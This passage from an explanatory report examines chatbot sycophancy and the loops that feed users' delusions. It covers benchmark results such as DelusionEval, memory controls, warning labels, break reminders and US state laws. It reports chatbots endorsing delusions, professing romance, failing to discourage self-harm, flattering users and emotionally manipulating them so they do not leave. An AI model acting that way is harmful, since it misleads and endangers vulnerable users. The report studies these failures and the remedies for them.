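The published analysis can't show whether memory played a part, because none of its 28 codes records whether a chatbot drew on it. The researchers also removed hidden messages from the ChatGPT logs, such as background instructions and context that users do not see, though they note that this text can influence the visible reply. If a hidden note about a user's supposed powers had prompted an answer, the analysed log might show only the answer.

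Some users carried memories from one conversation to the next themselves, so switching off the product's memory would not have broken the loop. One asked the chatbot for a special message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another and kept refining it. The chatbot told the user that the message had produced "emergent behavior". Sharma and colleagues also found people in romantic relationships with Claude who kept "memory files" with names, anniversaries and a shared history.

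In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI now accepts that some dangers become visible only when several conversations are read together. This is about detecting risk, and does not show that memory creates it.

Researchers could answer this more directly with complete logs. If a deluded user opens a new conversation with an ordinary question and the chatbot mentions the delusion first, the information must have come from memory or standing instructions, and a record of the stored notes would show which. If the user mentions it first, the user has restarted the loop. Researchers could then compare how quickly the delusion grows in each case, but nobody has published such a comparison.

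## Attempts to weaken the loop

Developers, researchers and lawmakers have tried to weaken the loop, although they don't yet know how much of it depends on the chatbot's memory. Some measures change what the chatbot says or stores, while others try to change how people respond to it or how long they use it. Researchers have tested chatbots' replies much more thoroughly than they have tested whether any of these measures leaves people with more accurate beliefs.

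### Replaying delusional conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests other models using the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, drawn from the collection described in the previous section. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages, each a clear example of at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest in the user. A tested model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which GPT-5.1 scores. For the user's next message, the model again receives the original conversation, without its own earlier reply.

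The table shows the percentage of replies with four of the behaviours, for six of the 16 models tested and for the original chatbots.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Attributed grand significance | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.8 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 23.6 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.1 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
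| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

The original chatbots look worst partly because the researchers chose passages in which they had behaved badly. GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies, but when it answered the same messages again, it endorsed delusions in 37% of its replies, compared with 85% originally. More than half of GPT-5.4's apparent improvement on the originals would therefore have appeared with GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues add that the test may underestimate the problem in real products because it leaves out hidden instructions and memories from other conversations, which the original chatbots may have had.

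The fall in replies endorsing delusions, from 37% with GPT-4o to 1% with GPT-5.4, is a fairer measure of progress. But newer models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions half as often as the newer GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 62% of its replies, compared with 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. More reasoning before the reply made little difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

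A low score for endorsing delusions doesn't guarantee a good reply. The small model Qwen3.5-9B endorsed delusions in 9% of its replies but discouraged self-harm in only 6%.

GPT-5.4 behaved worse in longer conversations. With 350 earlier messages added, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases, up from 30.0%. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies claiming a relationship with the user by about 6. These estimates account for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, so GPT-5.4 was not simply copying them. Sycophancy showed no clear change. However, a different and usually older chatbot had written the earlier replies, and GPT-5.4 might never have let a conversation reach that point. The user's messages were also fixed, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have calmed the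 user.

In an earlier test, *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) ran eight models through 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns, in which an invented user moved from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to acting on it. Models scored 0 if they challenged the delusion, 1 if they went along with it without confirming it, and 2 if they confirmed or extended it. The average score was 0.91, and individual models ranged from 0.26 (Claude Sonnet 4) to 1.34 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion and the plan to act on it, as real users may well do. In 40% of the conversations, the model never suggested seeking help.

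Developers can also change the user's message before the model answers it. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more sycophantic towards statements than questions, and that turning statements into questions reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the same pattern, with "I am convinced" drawing more agreement than "I believe". It also found more sycophancy on hobbies and social relationships than on medical or mental health topics. Rephrasing would turn Maya's "Dana takes me for granted" into "Does Dana take me for granted?", but the model would still receive the notes that record the complaint as her settled view.

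### Controls over memory

ChatGPT and Claude let users inspect, correct and delete stored information. They now also offer conversations that neither use nor add to memory, and projects with their own separate memory.

These controls interrupt different parts of the loop. A separate project for travel would have kept Maya's complaint about Dana out of her plans for a weekend away. But a project for her friendships would collect every complaint in one place. Deleting a note helps only if the chatbot can't find the same complaint in an old conversation and Maya doesn't bring it up again herself.

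There is little evidence on how many people use these controls. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. Some users had used custom instructions or memory to tell the chatbot to challenge their reasoning, so memory can also carry a request for disagreement from one conversation to the next. People who discuss ChatGPT online probably change its settings more often than most users.

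No published trial seems to have given people these controls and measured whether their beliefs changed. The two large trials that switched memory off for some people found little effect on how they felt about the chatbot. Technical fixes, such as storing the chatbot's corrections along with the user's opinions, work even for people who never open the settings.

The simplest way to weaken the loop is to start a new conversation, and the results for long conversations give some reason to think this helps. According to Noshin and colleagues, Anthropic recommends that users who want to avoid sycophancy start new conversations, use neutral wording, check other sources and talk to someone they trust.

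### Warning labels

Another approach is to warn users and leave the chatbot unchanged. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew about sycophancy spiralled much less often. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people who discussed a real quarrel with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. One group saw a banner above the chat that said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. A second group's banner said that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A third group's banner also said that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being. A fourth group saw no banner.

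The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger labels slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their rating of its objectivity and their wish to use it again (d = 0.11 to 0.18). These two labels did not significantly change how right people felt they were in the quarrel or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The labels may have helped more than the paper's title suggests. The stronger labels reduced the feeling of being right by 0.08 and 0.09, almost as much as the significant drop of 0.11 in perceived objectivity. Given the margins of error, the true reduction could be as large as about 0.2, a third of the gap Cheng and colleagues found between agreeable and critical conversations. A label could therefore reduce the chatbot's influence a little, but is unlikely to remove it.

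Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots may influence users by making them feel understood, a feeling that none of the labels reduced. The simulated users had no such feelings. Real users may also accept that chatbots flatter people but assume they are not being flattered themselves.

### Reminders to stop

Reminders to take a break act on a later link in the loop, where the user returns with another message. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in 2025. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* reports that the company measures success by return visits, not by the length of sessions. That removes one reason to prolong a conversation, but a user who returns every evening with the same grievance still counts as a success. No published trial seems to have tested whether the reminders shorten conversations or affect what people believe.

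Some companion apps discourage people from leaving instead of trying to weaken the loop. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which many apps answered users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation. Users then stayed longer, with up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye.

Several laws require a different reminder, that the chatbot is not human. Researchers quoted by MSUToday (2026) say there is little evidence for it. One of them, Celeste Campos-Castillo, argues in UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and expect it not to judge them. The researchers also warn that repeated reminders could distress people who depend on a chatbot for company. They base this warning on related research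 and did not test the reminders. The plain AI label in the quarrel experiment neither improved nor worsened the measured outcomes, which did not include distress.

### Chatbots that question the user

A chatbot can also ask Maya what she knows about Dana's month before it gives an opinion. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 31 people discuss three moral dilemmas with sycophantic and neutral chatbots. Sycophantic replies made people more confident in their decisions and less open-minded. Neutral replies felt uncomfortable at first but led to more flexible thinking. The study is small, and it measured reasoning about set dilemmas, which is easier to change than an opinion of a friend.

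A chatbot that asks questions also takes more of the user's time and effort. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions that were harder to use. One version answered only with questions that challenged the user's premises, and another made people draft their own answer before they could see the chatbot's. All six increased people's workload and the time they needed, but also made them feel that the text was more their own. Whether the extra effort helped depended on the person's goals. It sometimes kept people thinking about the task, but at other times they put it into getting round the restriction.

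*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a stronger test of the benefits, a randomised trial in people who had recently been through a breakup. It tested overit, a chatbot that challenges users' beliefs about the relationship. By the seventh day, distress had fallen more in people who had a single session with the chatbot than in a control group that only completed assessments. A smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. Some people found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, while others valued it. Since the control group had no chatbot, the trial can't show whether a gentler one would have worked as well.

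### When people want agreement

Some people welcome flattery even when they notice it. In Noshin and colleagues' Reddit data, about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.5% expressed negative ones. The researchers estimated these shares with lists of emotional words, which can easily misread sarcasm, so the figures show only that both views were common. Some who welcomed validation were dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said it had helped them to recognise abuse or get through a crisis. One commenter defended a person going through a divorce who had found ChatGPT helpful even though it never challenged her. Other users worried that constant validation was encouraging people to cut themselves off from friends.

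The first group has reasons beyond wanting to hear pleasant things, even though most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment picked the sycophantic version. Someone leaving an abusive partner may have heard for years that they were overreacting, and a chatbot that defends the partner by default could repeat the harm. It would also often be wrong. If Dana does take Maya for granted, a chatbot that always excuses Dana is as unreliable as one that always agrees with Maya, because neither bases its answers on the facts of the quarrel.

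Continuity is similarly valuable, since a user who has explained a bereavement once may not want to explain it again every evening. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should adjust the amount of affirmation to the situation, with professional supervision for vulnerable people. A chatbot would then have to judge from the user's account alone whether they need support or a second opinion.

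### Rules on long and repeated use

In the United States, states have gone further than Congress in regulating chatbots. New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), in force since 5 November 2025, covers adults as well as children. At the start of an interaction, a companion chatbot must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, though this opening notice is required at most once a day. If the interaction continues, the chatbot must repeat the notice at least every three hours.

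California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its companion chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

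At one exchange a minute, a user and a chatbot would produce 360 messages in the three hours before the first break reminder. That is slightly more than the number that made GPT-5.4 noticeably worse at discouraging self-harm. Someone who talks for 20 minutes every night would never see a reminder. Neither law limits what a chatbot may remember or how much it may agree with its user.

New York's next law bans 12 chatbot features for minors, including flattery or sycophancy and the use of information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters that the chatbot acquired in an earlier session or more than 12 hours earlier (New York State Senate, 2026, *S. 9051-B*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers most chatbots that hold an ongoing conversation,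 not only companion apps, and companies must check users' ages before they offer the banned features to adults. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

The law does not define flattery or sycophancy, and researchers' measures differ widely. Some count an answer as sycophantic only if it never hints that the user was wrong, while others count any summary of what the user has just said. A regulator would need a stricter standard. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement*, the November 2026 mental health commentary, calls for validated measures of sycophancy before release and independent monitoring afterwards, as with side effects from medicines.

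California passed further laws to protect children in September 2026. Levy reports that chatbot developers must assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the package also limits chatbot sessions.

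New York's limit on memory is the most direct legal attempt to break the loop between conversations. If Maya were 16, her chatbot could not use last week's complaint about Dana unless she raised it again. But the same rule applies when a teenager who mentioned self-harm yesterday asks a question today that seems harmless on its own. The law's text makes no exception for using old information to recognise such danger.
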